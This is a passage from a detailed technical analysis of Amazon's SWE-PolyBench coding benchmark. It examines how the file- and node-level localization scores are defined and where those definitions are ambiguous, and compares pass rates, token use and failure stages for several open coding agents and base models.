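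Let *r* be the repository before the fix, *r*\* the repository with the gold patch and *r*′ the repository with the agent's patch. The expression *r*\* ∖ *r* stands for the differences between two versions, and a function F extracts the paths of the changed files from those differences. This gives a gold set *G* and a predicted set *P*:

$$G = F(r^{*} \smallsetminus r), \qquad P = F(r' \smallsetminus r).$$

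The researchers define these sets but don't print the two ratios, which in their standard form are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap P|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap P|}{|P|}.$$

In an example from AWS, the repair belongs in `file.py`. An agent that changes only other files gets a file score of 0. If it changes `file.py` and one other file, its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/2.

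The gold patch leaves out the developer's tests, whereas *r*′ ∖ *r* contains everything the agent changed. Taken literally, the definition gives a precision of 1/2 to an agent that repairs the one right file and either adds a new file with a test for its repair or leaves behind a script it wrote to reproduce the bug. The harness may remove such files before scoring, but the paper doesn't mention such a step.

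### The same scores for classes and functions

A source file can contain thousands of lines, so an agent can choose the right file and still change the wrong function. The node-level scores detect this. They use only the modules, classes and functions in a concrete syntax tree, which contains much more detail than they need. Anoop Deoras, one of the researchers, also mentioned variables when he described the trees to VentureBeat, but the scores don't include them.

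For each changed file, a function CST returns the part of the tree that a patch touches. A second function, Paths, lists every route from the root of that partial tree to one of its leaves. The gold and predicted sets then become

$$G = \text{Paths}(\text{CST}(r^{*} \smallsetminus r,\, r^{*})), \qquad P = \text{Paths}(\text{CST}(r' \smallsetminus r,\, r')),$$

and the formulas for recall and precision stay the same. A path such as `cart.py` → `Cart` → `total` names the file, the class and the method. The whole path is necessary because several classes in a project may each have a method called `total`. It contains no code, so two completely different edits to the same method produce the same path.

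An invented example shows how the two levels differ. An online shop charges the wrong tax on discounted orders. The developer fixes this by changing two methods in `cart.py` and one function in `tax.py`. The agent changes one of those two methods, then edits a function in `receipt.py` that prints the total.

| Path | Gold patch changes it | Agent changes it |
|---|---|---|
| `cart.py` → `Cart` → `total` | Yes | Yes |
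| `cart.py` → `Cart` → `apply_discount` | Yes | No |
| `tax.py` → `tax_for` | Yes | No |
| `receipt.py` → `print_total` | No | Yes |

Each patch changes two files, and only `cart.py` is in both, so file recall and file precision are both 1/2. The agent changed two nodes, one of which is among the three nodes in the gold patch, so node recall is 1/3 and node precision is 1/2. The class `Cart` doesn't count separately because only the deepest changed node counts for each edit.

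Other attempts at the same task would score as follows:

| What the agent edits | File recall | File precision | Node recall | Node precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total` only | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| `total` and `apply_discount` | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| `remove_item`, another method of `Cart` | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three right nodes and five functions in `receipt.py` | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 3/8 |

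The agent that edits `remove_item` has perfect file precision even though it never changes the faulty code. The agent in the last row has perfect recall at both levels, but more than half of its edits are in places the developer didn't change. An agent could raise its recall by editing as much as possible, or keep its precision high by making a single safe edit, so neither score is very informative without the other.

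Node scores are usually lower than file scores, but they can be higher. The agent that edits both methods of `Cart` has a node recall of 2/3 and a file recall of 1/2, because two of the three changed functions are in one of the two files.

### Two definitions that can disagree

The paper's main text defines the node-level scores with paths, as above. Its appendix instead compares, for each task, the set of deepest nodes that the gold patch changes with the set of deepest nodes that the agent changes. The two definitions give the same result in the shop example, but they can differ when a patch changes both a class and a method inside it.

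The timer patch from the discussion of complexity labels is such a case. It edits the module, the class `Timer` and the method `remaining`, which form a single chain in the tree (module → `Timer` → `remaining`) with one leaf and therefore one path. The appendix's set contains all three nodes, or two if modules don't count. If an agent edits only `remaining`, its precision is 1 under every reading, but its recall depends on the reading.

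| Definition | Size of the gold set | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Root-to-leaf paths | 1 | 1 |
| Deepest changed nodes, without modules | 2 | 1/2 |
| Deepest changed nodes, with modules | 3 | 1/3 |

The researchers probably intended one method, since the main text refers to the appendix for details of how they build the trees. The two definitions agree if the harness records a separate path for each edit and ends it at the deepest changed node. The labels in the main text identify a particular part of the repository, but those in the appendix give only a node's kind, such as class or function. Under the appendix's definition, paths are therefore necessary to match a function in the agent's version with the same function in the developer's version.

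The disagreement over constructors can change the score here too. If the developer edits `__init__` in `Timer` and the agent edits the class attribute `unit`, the agent gets full marks under AWS's rule but 0 under the formal definition. AWS also mentions separate scores for classes and for functions, but the paper's results combine them.

The formulas build the gold tree from the repository after the gold patch and the predicted tree from the repository after the agent's patch, so the names chosen in each patch can affect the score. If the developer moves some logic into a new function called `round_tax`, and the agent writes an equivalent function called `round_amount`, the paths don't match and the agent loses both recall and precision. The same happens if the developer renames a method while fixing it and the agent keeps the old name. Deleted lines don't exist in the patched version, so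 the harness must assign each deletion to some surrounding node, but the paper doesn't explain how.

### From single tasks to a score for each language

Rashid and colleagues publish one recall and one precision per language at each level, but they give no formula for combining the tasks. There are two common methods. One computes a score for every task and takes the average, so that every task counts equally. The other pools the counts from all tasks before dividing, so that tasks with large gold patches count for more. For recall, with *n* tasks, they are

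$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|G_i \cap P_i|}{|G_i|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_i |G_i \cap P_i|}{\sum_i |G_i|}.$$

The two methods can give very different results. If an agent finds the only changed node in one task and none of the nine in another, its recall is 1/2 when averaged across tasks and 1/10 when the nodes are pooled. In the full set, pooling would give the 13% of tasks that change five or more files nearly half the weight in file recall. The appendix defines its sets separately for each task, which suggests averaging across tasks but doesn't confirm it.

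If an agent submits an empty patch, its recall is 0, but its precision is 0 divided by 0. The harness could count that as 0 or leave the task out of the average. An agent that submits patches for only half of the tasks, but edits exactly the right files in each of them, would have a file precision of 50% under the first rule and 100% under the second. The researchers don't say what precision they gave SWE-agent's 18 empty patches, but those are too few to affect its score much.

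A larger uncertainty is how node-level scoring handles the 263 tasks whose gold patches change no class or function. Their file scores are computed as usual, but their gold set of classes and functions is empty, so this time recall is 0 divided by 0. The paper's description of the metric lists modules as nodes, which would give a top-level edit in a source file something to match, but an earlier part of the paper restricts all later analyses to classes and functions.

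This matters most in TypeScript, where such tasks make up 30.6% of the total. If the harness gave each of them a recall of 0, no agent could average above 69.4%, and if it gave each a recall of 1, none could average below 30.6%. The highest TypeScript node recall in the paper is 23.6%, which rules out a recall of 1, at least if the researchers averaged over tasks. The published figures don't show whether the harness counts modules, skips these tasks or gives them 0.

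The paper also does not specify which JavaScript and TypeScript constructs count as functions. Developers in these languages often assign a function to a variable or pass an unnamed function directly to another function. A parser that recognises only named function declarations would attribute edits inside these functions to the surrounding code.

A gold patch can add a new file if no test checks the file's contents. The function F is defined to extract every changed path, so the new file belongs to the gold set, and an agent can match it only by choosing the same name and folder. The paper doesn't mention an exception.

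Anyone who wants to compare a new agent with the published figures should therefore run Amazon's harness rather than write a scoring program from the paper. The dataset supplies some of the necessary information. Its description on Hugging Face lists fields for the number of changed nodes and for the changed nodes themselves, and recommends them for evaluating the retrieval metrics. (It gives the type of the second field as a true-or-false value, which is probably a mistake, since one such value can't list several nodes.)

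The leaderboard is less useful for this purpose because its entries from April 2025 show pass rates but no localization scores. The instructions in *SWE-PolyBench Submission* call for no score except a pass rate, but they require entrants to upload every patch, so others can calculate a submitted agent's localization scores.

### What the scores count as a mistake

The localization scores count every departure from the gold patch as an error, but the gold patch is only one developer's solution. Suppose a program that imports spreadsheets crashes on rows with no date because the function `load_row` passes an empty value to `parse_date`. The developer changes `parse_date` to accept empty values, while the agent changes `load_row` to skip the call for those rows. If the tests import a whole row, both patches pass. The agent's node recall and precision are still 0, and so are its file scores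 if the two functions are in different files.

Conversely, an agent that only adds a comment to `parse_date` gets full marks at both levels, although the program still crashes. The scores don't depend on the size or content of an edit. Near misses also get no credit, so at node level, editing the function next to the faulty one counts the same as editing a function in an unrelated folder.

A developer's habits affect the scores too. If the pull request fixes one function and tidies three unrelated ones, an agent that edits only the faulty function has a node recall of 1/4. The release notes can also count as a changed file, even if the developer added only one line, so an agent that repairs the program without updating them loses file recall. A tool the agent uses to reformat a file automatically can change dozens of functions, which greatly lowers node precision without affecting how the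 program runs.

The scores are therefore most useful for failed patches. If a patch fails despite a high node recall, the agent probably found the right code but wrote a poor repair. If node recall is 0, the agent may have missed the fault, or it may have tried a reasonable repair elsewhere and made a mistake. You have to read the patch to tell which. When a patch passes all the tests, a low localization score is weak evidence of a problem, because the agent may have chosen another solution.

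### Edited code and viewed code

Localization scores also don't measure what an agent read. An agent that studied `parse_date`, understood the crash and then edited `load_row` would get the same scores as one that made the same edit without ever opening `parse_date`.

*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026), a later benchmark that drew on PB500 and three other collections for its tasks, instead scores which code an agent reads. It records the file and line numbers of all the code the agent inspects and compares them with a gold context, the code that experienced developers judged necessary for solving the issue. Recall is the share of the gold context that the agent viewed, and precision is the share of the viewed code that belongs to the gold context. The benchmark computes both for files, individual lines, and blocks such as classes, functions and interfaces. It also combines them into an F1 score, their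 harmonic mean, which would be 0.4 for the node scores in the first shop example.

A gold context normally contains more than a gold patch. In the shop example, `tax_for` might look up its percentages in `rates.py`. The fix doesn't require changing that file, but a programmer may have to read it to see what the function does with a discounted price. *CONTEXTBENCH* could therefore count `rates.py` as relevant, but an agent that edited it would lose precision in SWE-PolyBench.

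Low precision in SWE-PolyBench means that the agent changed code the developer didn't change, and each such change could introduce a new bug. In *CONTEXTBENCH* it means that the agent read a lot of code it didn't need, which uses extra time and money but leaves the program unchanged.

SWE-PolyBench's scores take much less work to produce than *CONTEXTBENCH*'s, because they require only two patches and a parser. *CONTEXTBENCH* needs a full record of each agent's run, and six of its authors and a group of other developers spent four months annotating its gold contexts. The annotators started from the gold patch and traced the code it depends on, so one developer's solution still influences what counts as relevant.

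## What pass rates did the open agents reach?

In early April 2025, Rashid and colleagues ran three open coding agents on SWE-PolyBench: Aider, Agentless and SWE-agent. All three used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also ran Aider with five other models, for a total of eight sets of results on the full benchmark. The best agent solved 14.1% of the tasks. They repeated all eight runs on PB500.

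### How the agents work

The agents differ in how much they let the base model decide. The SymPy issue about the crashing function `kernS` shows the differences well.

Aider is a chat program in which a programmer asks for changes and approves the edits. Aider (2024), the project's report on a SWE-bench Lite run, describes its main tool as a repository map, a compact summary of a project's files, classes and functions and the calls between them. For the SymPy crash, the model would read the issue and the map, request the full file containing `kernS`, and write an edit. Aider then checks the edit with a linter, which finds syntax errors without running the code, runs the project's existing tests, and sends any errors back to the model. Amazon's researchers switched off the chat and accepted every suggestion.

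Xia and colleagues designed Agentless because they thought that the models of 2024 were too easily confused to plan their own work. The program takes the model through the same three stages for every issue:

1. **Localization:** the model sees a tree of file names and picks suspicious files. It then sees the headers of the classes and functions in those files, chooses some of them, and finally narrows these down to the places to edit.
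2. **Repair:** the model writes many candidate patches, 40 per issue in the original experiments.
3. **Validation:** Agentless runs the project's existing tests on each candidate and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It also runs a reproduction test, which the model has written to trigger the reported bug, and then submits the patch that occurs most often among those left.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing code, and lets it decide every step. At each step the model writes a short thought and one command, then reads the output. It might search for `kernS`, open the file, replace a few lines and run the example from the issue. To limit how much the model has to read, the commands show at most 100 lines of a file at a time and at most 50 search results. They also reject edits that contain syntax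 errors. With these commands, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 11.0% with only an ordinary Linux command line.

Language model developers continued to use both designs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, adopted Agentless with a simpler localization stage. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, used mini-SWE-agent, a much smaller successor to SWE-agent, for SWE-bench Multilingual.

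### What Amazon changed

An agent needs the right command to run a project's tests and a parser to interpret the results. Aider and Agentless both assumed that projects used pytest. Rashid and colleagues judged it too much work to supply commands for every task and parsers for every test program, so they removed the test-running step from both agents. Their harness already needs commands and parsers for grading, but reusing them might have shown the agents which tests would decide the result.

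The researchers don't mention an exception for Python, so even the Python scores probably come from weakened versions of the two agents. Aider's own experiments give a rough idea of how much this lowers the scores. On SWE-bench Lite, a small program restarted Aider up to six times until an edit passed the linter and the existing tests. The first attempt solved 20.3% of the tasks, and the whole procedure solved 26.3%. On 570 tasks from the main SWE-bench, Aider (2024) reported a pass rate of 17.0% with one attempt and 18.9% with two, the maximum allowed. These gains also include the effect of the extra attempts and a second model.

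Agentless's reproduction tests were unreliable. In the original experiments on 300 tasks, Xia and colleagues obtained 213 tests that triggered the reported bug, but only 94 of them passed with the gold patch applied. Agentless limited the damage from bad reproduction tests by first screening candidate patches with the existing tests, but Agentless-PB lacked this screening step.

Agentless also relied on Python's own parser to find classes and functions. For Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, Amazon's researchers replaced it with tree-sitter, which parses many languages, and added commands for running reproduction tests. The original agent also used the Python parser to tidy patches before counting identical ones. The researchers don't say what replaced it for that step.

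SWE-agent could still run tests, because the model types the commands itself. But the researchers could not install it in the containers for 129 tasks, even after trying a second image that added a separate copy of Python to the original. SWE-agent-PB worked on those tasks in the substitute JavaScript image, and 18 ended with empty patches. The substitute image may also have hurt its results on the other 111, because an agent can read and edit code there but may not be able to run it.

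### Pass rates by language

The table gives the percentage of the full set that each agent solved, with standard errors.

| Agent and base model | Python | Java | TypeScript | JavaScript | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.1 ± 2.95 | 10.9 ± 2.44 | 4.7 ± 0.77 | 7.2 ± 0.81 | 7.8 ± 0.59 |
| SWE-agent-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.1 ± 3.05 | 16.4 ± 2.88 | 10.2 ± 1.10 | 6.5 ± 0.77 | 10.2 ± 0.66 |
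| Aider-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.1 ± 3.05 | 15.8 ± 2.86 | 13.0 ± 1.24 | 12.6 ± 1.04 | 14.1 ± 0.77 |
| Aider-PB, DeepSeek R1 | 18.1 ± 2.81 | 12.1 ± 2.55 | 11.5 ± 1.17 | 10.1 ± 0.95 | 11.5 ± 0.71 |
| Aider-PB, Claude Haiku | 18.1 ± 2.81 | 11.5 ± 2.49 | 9.7 ± 1.09 | 8.1 ± 0.85 | 9.9 ± 0.65 |
| Aider-PB, Llama 3.3 70B | 11.1 ± 2.27 | 9.1 ± 2.24 | 6.4 ± 0.91 | 4.2 ± 0.62 | 6.0 ± 0.52 |
| Aider-PB, Mistral-Large | 7.0 ± 1.83 | 6.7 ± 1.96 | 6.9 ± 0.93 | 4.8 ± 0.66 | 5.9 ± 0.51 |
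| Aider-PB, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 12.6 ± 2.40 | 5.5 ± 1.78 | 5.8 ± 0.86 | 3.5 ± 0.57 | 5.3 ± 0.48 |

Aider-PB on Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest overall pass rate, but its lead over SWE-agent-PB comes entirely from JavaScript and TypeScript. Each agent solved 48 Python tasks, and SWE-agent-PB solved one more Java task than Aider-PB (27 compared with 26). Aider-PB solved 128 JavaScript tasks compared with SWE-agent-PB's 66, and 95 TypeScript tasks compared with 74. If every language counted equally, Aider-PB's lead would fall from 3.9 to 2.1 percentage points.

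The heavy weighting of JavaScript and TypeScript was partly deliberate. Anoop Deoras of AWS told VentureBeat that his team over-represented them because SWE-bench already covered Python. This weighting lowers the overall pass rates because the agents mostly did worst in these two languages.

Python has the highest pass rate in all eight rows, and JavaScript has the lowest in seven. The researchers single out TypeScript as a weak language, but it comes last only for Agentless-PB. For Aider-PB on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap between Python and JavaScript is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between Python and Java is less certain, at about two standard errors. All eight runs used the same 199 Python tasks, so Python could rank first in every run because those tasks happened to be easy.

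Aider-PB with Mistral-Large was barely better at Python than at TypeScript, solving 7.0% of the Python tasks and 6.9% of the TypeScript tasks. In each of the other seven rows, the Python rate is more than 1.5 times the TypeScript rate. AWS states that Python is the strongest language for all agents, which is only just true here. The estimate is rough because Mistral-Large solved only 14 Python tasks, but it would have solved about 25 if its Python advantage had been as large as Aider-PB's with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

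Rashid and colleagues call the Python rates modest compared with those on SWE-bench, and they were lower than the best SWE-bench entries of the time. But Aider-PB and SWE-agent-PB both reached 24.1% in Python, which is higher than the 18.9% Aider had scored on its SWE-bench sample and the 12.5% Yang and colleagues had reported for SWE-agent on the full benchmark. Those earlier runs used older base models, so the comparison doesn't show which benchmark is harder.

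The ranking also changed. On SWE-bench Lite in 2024, Agentless led the open agents with 32.0%, compared with 26.3% for Aider and 23.0% for SWE-agent, but it came last on SWE-PolyBench. One plausible reason is that it no longer had the existing tests. Another is the base model, since the 32.0% came from GPT-4o and Agentless may suit that model better.

### The effect of the base model

Only Aider-PB ran on several base models, and its overall pass rate ranged from 5.3% to 14.1% depending on the model. When all three agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their pass rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%. The choice of agent therefore mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper model, solved more tasks in Aider-PB (9.9%) than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in Agentless-PB (7.8%).

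The second-best model was the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The last model in the table is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. It scored 0.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, a difference of about one standard error.

### Token use

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short pieces of words. Companies usually charge for a model by the token. The researchers report the average number of tokens per task. The last column divides the input tokens for the whole benchmark by the number of solved tasks.

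| Agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Input tokens per task | Output tokens per task | Tasks solved | Input tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider-PB | 64,521 | 845 | 297 | 0.46 million |
| SWE-agent-PB | 338,828 | 679 | 215 | 3.3 million |
| Agentless-PB | 315,461 | 10,900 | 165 | 4.0 million |

Aider-PB solved the most tasks with about a fifth of the input tokens that the other two agents used. Much of the difference comes from its design, since the model reads a map of the repository and a few files instead of exploring step by step. The missing test step probably reduced input too, because Aider normally sends test failures back to the model for another try. SWE-agent-PB sends the model a record of its earlier steps with each request for the next command, so its input grows over a long run.

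Agentless-PB used about four times as many tokens as the original Agentless, which used 78,166 per task on SWE-bench Lite. Larger repositories may partly explain this, because the model has to read a longer list of files.

SWE-agent-PB's output count looks too low. Even in a run of only ten steps, 679 tokens would average 68 per step for the agent's thoughts and commands, including all the code it wrote. Xia and colleagues mention agents that take 30 or 40 steps. The researchers don't explain the figure, and the input counts are a safer basis for comparing cost.

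### Bug fixes, feature requests and refactoring

| Agent and base model | Bug fix (1,572 tasks) | Feature request (463) | Refactoring (62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.8% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| SWE-agent-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.2% | 9.5% | 16.1% |
| Aider-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.8% | 15.1% | 12.9% |
| Aider-PB, DeepSeek R1 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| Aider-PB, Claude Haiku | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
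| Aider-PB, Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| Aider-PB, Mistral-Large | 5.7% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Aider-PB, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 5.9% | 3.2% | 6.5% |

AWS concludes from these results that different agents are strong at different types of task, but there are too few refactoring tasks to support that. SWE-agent-PB solved ten of them (16.1%) and Aider-PB solved eight (12.9%), with standard errors of more than four percentage points. AWS also mentions variation between several runs of the same agent, but the published table has only one result for each combination of agent and model.

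The evidence is stronger that Agentless-PB does worse on feature requests, where its pass rate is nearly three standard errors below its rate on bug fixes. Its method may suit bugs better, because a model can write a test that triggers a reported crash but has less information for testing a feature that doesn't exist yet. Aider-PB and SWE-agent-PB did about equally well on both types with the same base model.

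### Larger changes

All eight combinations did best on tasks whose gold patch changes a single file.

| Agent and base model | 1 file (1,085 tasks) | 2 files (417) | 3 files (200) | 4 files (130) | 5 or more (278) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.8% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| SWE-agent-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 10.6% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Aider-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.7% | 13.9% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 7.9% |
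| Aider-PB, DeepSeek R1 | 14.9% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| Aider-PB, Claude Haiku | 12.9% | 8.6% | 4.0% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Aider-PB, Llama 3.3 70B | 8.3% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Aider-PB, Mistral-Large | 7.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Aider-PB, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7.5% | 4.6% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.2% |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Aider-PB's pass rate falls from 17.7% on tasks involving one file to about 8% (47 of 608) on tasks involving three or more. Pass rates show no clear further decline after three files. SWE-agent-PB did better on tasks with five or more files than on those with four, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

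Agents may struggle to coordinate edits across files, but other factors could also explain these results. Rashid and colleagues warn that the tests for these tasks may be more specific, and nobody had checked them by hand. Larger pull requests may also come with more tests, and failing any one of them fails the task. The mix of languages could matter too, but the researchers don't break these results down by language.

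The syntax-tree categories show a similar pattern. The single-function and single-class columns overlap with the two "only" columns, so the groups add up to more than 2,110 tasks.

| Agent and base model | None (263 tasks) | Single function (848) | Function only (1,431) | Single class (25) | Class only (30) | Mixed (386) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.8% | 11.2% | 8.7% | 32.0% | 26.7% | 5.7% |
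| SWE-agent-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.4% | 11.3% | 9.6% | 52.0% | 46.7% | 6.5% |
| Aider-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.8% | 17.0% | 13.8% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 9.3% |
| Aider-PB, DeepSeek R1 | 17.5% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 8.3% |
| Aider-PB, Claude Haiku | 16.3% | 12.3% | 9.3% | 24.0% | 23.3% | 6.5% |
| Aider-PB, Llama 3.3 70B | 11.4% | 7.4% | 5.2% | 32.0% | 26.7% | 3.6% |
| Aider-PB, Mistral-Large | 11.8% | 7.1% | 5.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 2.6% |
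| Aider-PB, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7.6% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 28.0% | 26.7% | 3.1% |

The pass rates in the table are highest for single-class and class-only tasks, but these categories contain only 25 and 30 tasks, respectively. SWE-agent-PB solved 14 of the 30 class-only tasks and Aider-PB solved 11, and both rates have standard errors of about nine percentage points. Eleven of the 30 tasks are in Python, a much larger share than in the benchmark as a whole, so the agents' strength in Python may partly explain the high pass rates.

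The researchers attribute the low pass rates on Mixed tasks to the tasks' complexity. The number of places to edit may matter more than whether a task combines changes to classes and functions. If the single-function tasks all belong to the function-only group, the other 583 tasks in that group change two or more functions. Aider-PB on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 9% of those, the same as its rate on Mixed tasks. The other two agents' pass rates are also nearly the same on both sets of tasks.

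Agentless-PB solved ten of the 263 tasks in the None category, in which the gold patch changes no class or function. Aider-PB solved 52 with the same model. Agentless looks for faults by narrowing a file down to its classes and functions, which helps little when the change belongs in a configuration file or a type definition. Most None tasks are in TypeScript, but they explain only a small part of Agentless-PB's poor result there. If it had solved None tasks at the same rate as tasks that change only functions, it would have solved about 13 more, and its TypeScript pass rate would still have been at most 6.4%.

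The paper's text and table disagree on pass rates for some categories. The text gives 25–40% for class-only and single-class tasks and 8–15% for Mixed tasks, while the table gives 26.7–52.0% and 5.7–9.3% for the three agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table is the better source because its rates and group sizes reproduce each agent's total number of solved tasks.

### More informative issues

The researchers also compared pass rates by how informative their model rated each issue. Pass rates were higher overall for issues that describe the problem well, hint at the solution or identify where to make the change. The paper shows this only in charts without exact values, so the size of the effect is unclear.

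Rashid and colleagues take this as confirmation that missing details make a task harder. That is plausible, but they didn't rewrite any issues to see whether the same task became easier. Informative issues may simply describe easier problems, since a user can often say exactly where a small bug is but not where a fault spans several files. The model that rated the issues also received the gold patch, and it may have rated descriptions as more complete when the patch was short.

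## Does editing the right code go with solving the task?

Agents that edit more of the right code generally solve more tasks, but they still fail many tasks after finding the right place. The table gives the localization scores that Rashid and colleagues measured in April 2025 for the three open agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each cell shows recall / precision in percent.

| Agent | Level | Python | Java | JavaScript | TypeScript |
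|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless-PB | File | 60.9 / 77.6 | 29.5 / 49.7 | 23.4 / 35.2 | 17.5 / 27.7 |
| SWE-agent-PB | File | 59.7 / 44.2 | 51.6 / 58.5 | 27.5 / 28.5 | 29.8 / 36.4 |
| Aider-PB | File | 58.2 / 73.8 | 41.7 / 65.1 | 37.1 / 53.5 | 33.3 / 52.0 |
| Agentless-PB | Node | 38.2 / 63.6 | 20.6 / 38.9 | 18.9 / 27.6 | 17.2 / 22.9 |
| SWE-agent-PB | Node | 38.6 / 61.1 | 32.5 / 52.3 | 28.8 / 23.7 | 21.7 / 20.6 |
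| Aider-PB | Node | 36.7 / 59.9 | 29.2 / 51.1 | 30.5 / 39.9 | 20.2 / 26.7 |

The table includes the highest file recall for every language except TypeScript, where Aider-PB on DeepSeek R1 reached 33.8%. Even the best combinations of agent and model missed almost two-thirds of the right files in JavaScript and TypeScript.

The node figures in the paper's text don't match its table. In the text, Python leads the other languages by 7.7 percentage points in node recall and 12.5 in node precision, but the best values in the table are only 6.1 and 11.3 points apart. Leaving out SWE-agent-PB gives exactly the text's figures (38.2 − 30.5 and 63.6 − 51.1). That would also explain why Aider-PB is described as the leader for Java nodes and Agentless-PB for Python nodes, when SWE-agent-PB has the best Java scores and the best Python recall. The researchers probably wrote that paragraph without SWE-agent-PB's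 node scores, so the table is the better source.

### Necessary but not sufficient?

Rashid and colleagues conclude that high localization scores are mostly necessary but not sufficient for high pass rates. As evidence that they aren't sufficient, they cite Agentless-PB, which has the best file scores in Python but solved only 20.1% of the Python tasks, while the other two agents each solved 24.1%. The difference is eight of 199 tasks, or about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

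Aider-PB on Mistral-Large is a more convincing example. Its Python node recall of 38.1% nearly equals the best in the paper, but it solved only 14 Python tasks, while Aider-PB on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 48. Its file precision was 55.9%, but its node precision was only 16.7%. It also generated 7,319 output tokens per task, almost nine times as many as Aider-PB on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mistral-Large may have rewritten large parts of the right files, which would raise its recall even if it hadn't identified the faulty function.

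The averages also put a lower limit on how often agents failed despite finding the right files. Suppose Agentless-PB edited every right file in each Python task it solved. Its other tasks must then have had an average file recall of at least (60.9 − 20.1) / 79.9, or 51%, to bring the overall average up to 60.9%. In its failed Python attempts, then, the agent still edited about half of the right files on average. (This assumes that the published scores are averages over tasks, which the paper doesn't confirm.)

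Across the eight combinations of agent and model, file recall and pass rate rise together, with rank correlations from 0.79 in Java to 0.89 in Python. This doesn't show that good localization is necessary for solving a task. A better model will tend to be better at both finding and repairing faults, so the correlation would appear even if neither skill depended on the other. Six of the eight combinations also use the same agent. Testing necessity would require checking whether individual solved tasks had high recall, and Rashid and colleagues publish only averages.

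*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual tasks, but for this question it used SWE-bench Verified, not SWE-PolyBench. In 93.7% of the 350 tasks that at least two models solved, the successful patches changed exactly the same functions. Only 8.6% of successful runs edited less than 80% of the functions in the developer's gold patch, and some of those runs fixed the bug in a completely different place. So a successful patch usually changes the same functions as the developer's, at least in Python and on tasks easy enough for two models to solve.

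### A puzzle in SWE-agent-PB's precision

SWE-agent-PB's Python file precision is 44.2%, far below its node precision of 61.1%. For the other two agents, file precision is about 14 points higher than node precision.

The paper doesn't explain this. One possible reason is that SWE-agent-PB left behind scripts it had written to reproduce bugs. These would count as wrongly changed files, but they wouldn't lower node precision if they contained no functions or classes. The Java results fit this explanation. Java code has to be inside a class, so a leftover script would lower both scores, and SWE-agent-PB's file precision in Java is higher than its node precision. The JavaScript results fit less well, because JavaScript scripts don't need functions, yet node precision is still lower than file precision. Counting the new files in the agent's patches would test the idea.

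Whatever the cause, the low file precision didn't stop SWE-agent-PB from tying for the best Python pass rate.

### Where newer agents fail

Kim and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS AI Labs, followed what agents did during a run instead of looking only at the final patch. Their method, TRAJEVAL, divides a run into searching for files, reading functions and editing functions. At each stage it computes recall and precision against the gold patch. It then assigns every failed run to the first stage at which recall falls below one half:

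- **Search:** the agent opened fewer than half of the files that the gold patch changes.
- **Read:** it opened enough files but saw fewer than half of the changed functions.
- **Edit-Target:** it saw enough of the functions but edited fewer than half of them.
- **Edit-Quality:** it edited at least half of the right functions, but the patch still failed.

The researchers ran three agents, SWE-agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent, on SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench Verified. OpenHands has separate tools for reading files, writing files and running commands, while LiveSWEAgent uses only the command line. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five sizes and variants of Alibaba's Qwen3. Connection errors prevented two small Qwen3 models from completing the LiveSWEAgent runs, which left 19 combinations of agent and model and 16,758 runs, including 7,258 on PolyBench Verified.

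The next table combines the failure counts for the five stronger models: the two GPT-5 models, Qwen3-235B and two Qwen3-Coder models.

| Benchmark and agent | Failed runs | Search | Read | Edit-Target | Edit-Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | 992 | 11% | 8% | 13% | 67% |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | 1,112 | 11% | 9% | 16% | 64% |
| SWE-bench Verified, LiveSWEAgent | 1,377 | 17% | 24% | 9% | 50% |
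| PolyBench Verified, SWE-agent | 1,267 | 29% | 34% | 10% | 27% |
| PolyBench Verified, OpenHands | 1,273 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 30% |
| PolyBench Verified, LiveSWEAgent | 1,492 | 30% | 53% | 3% | 14% |

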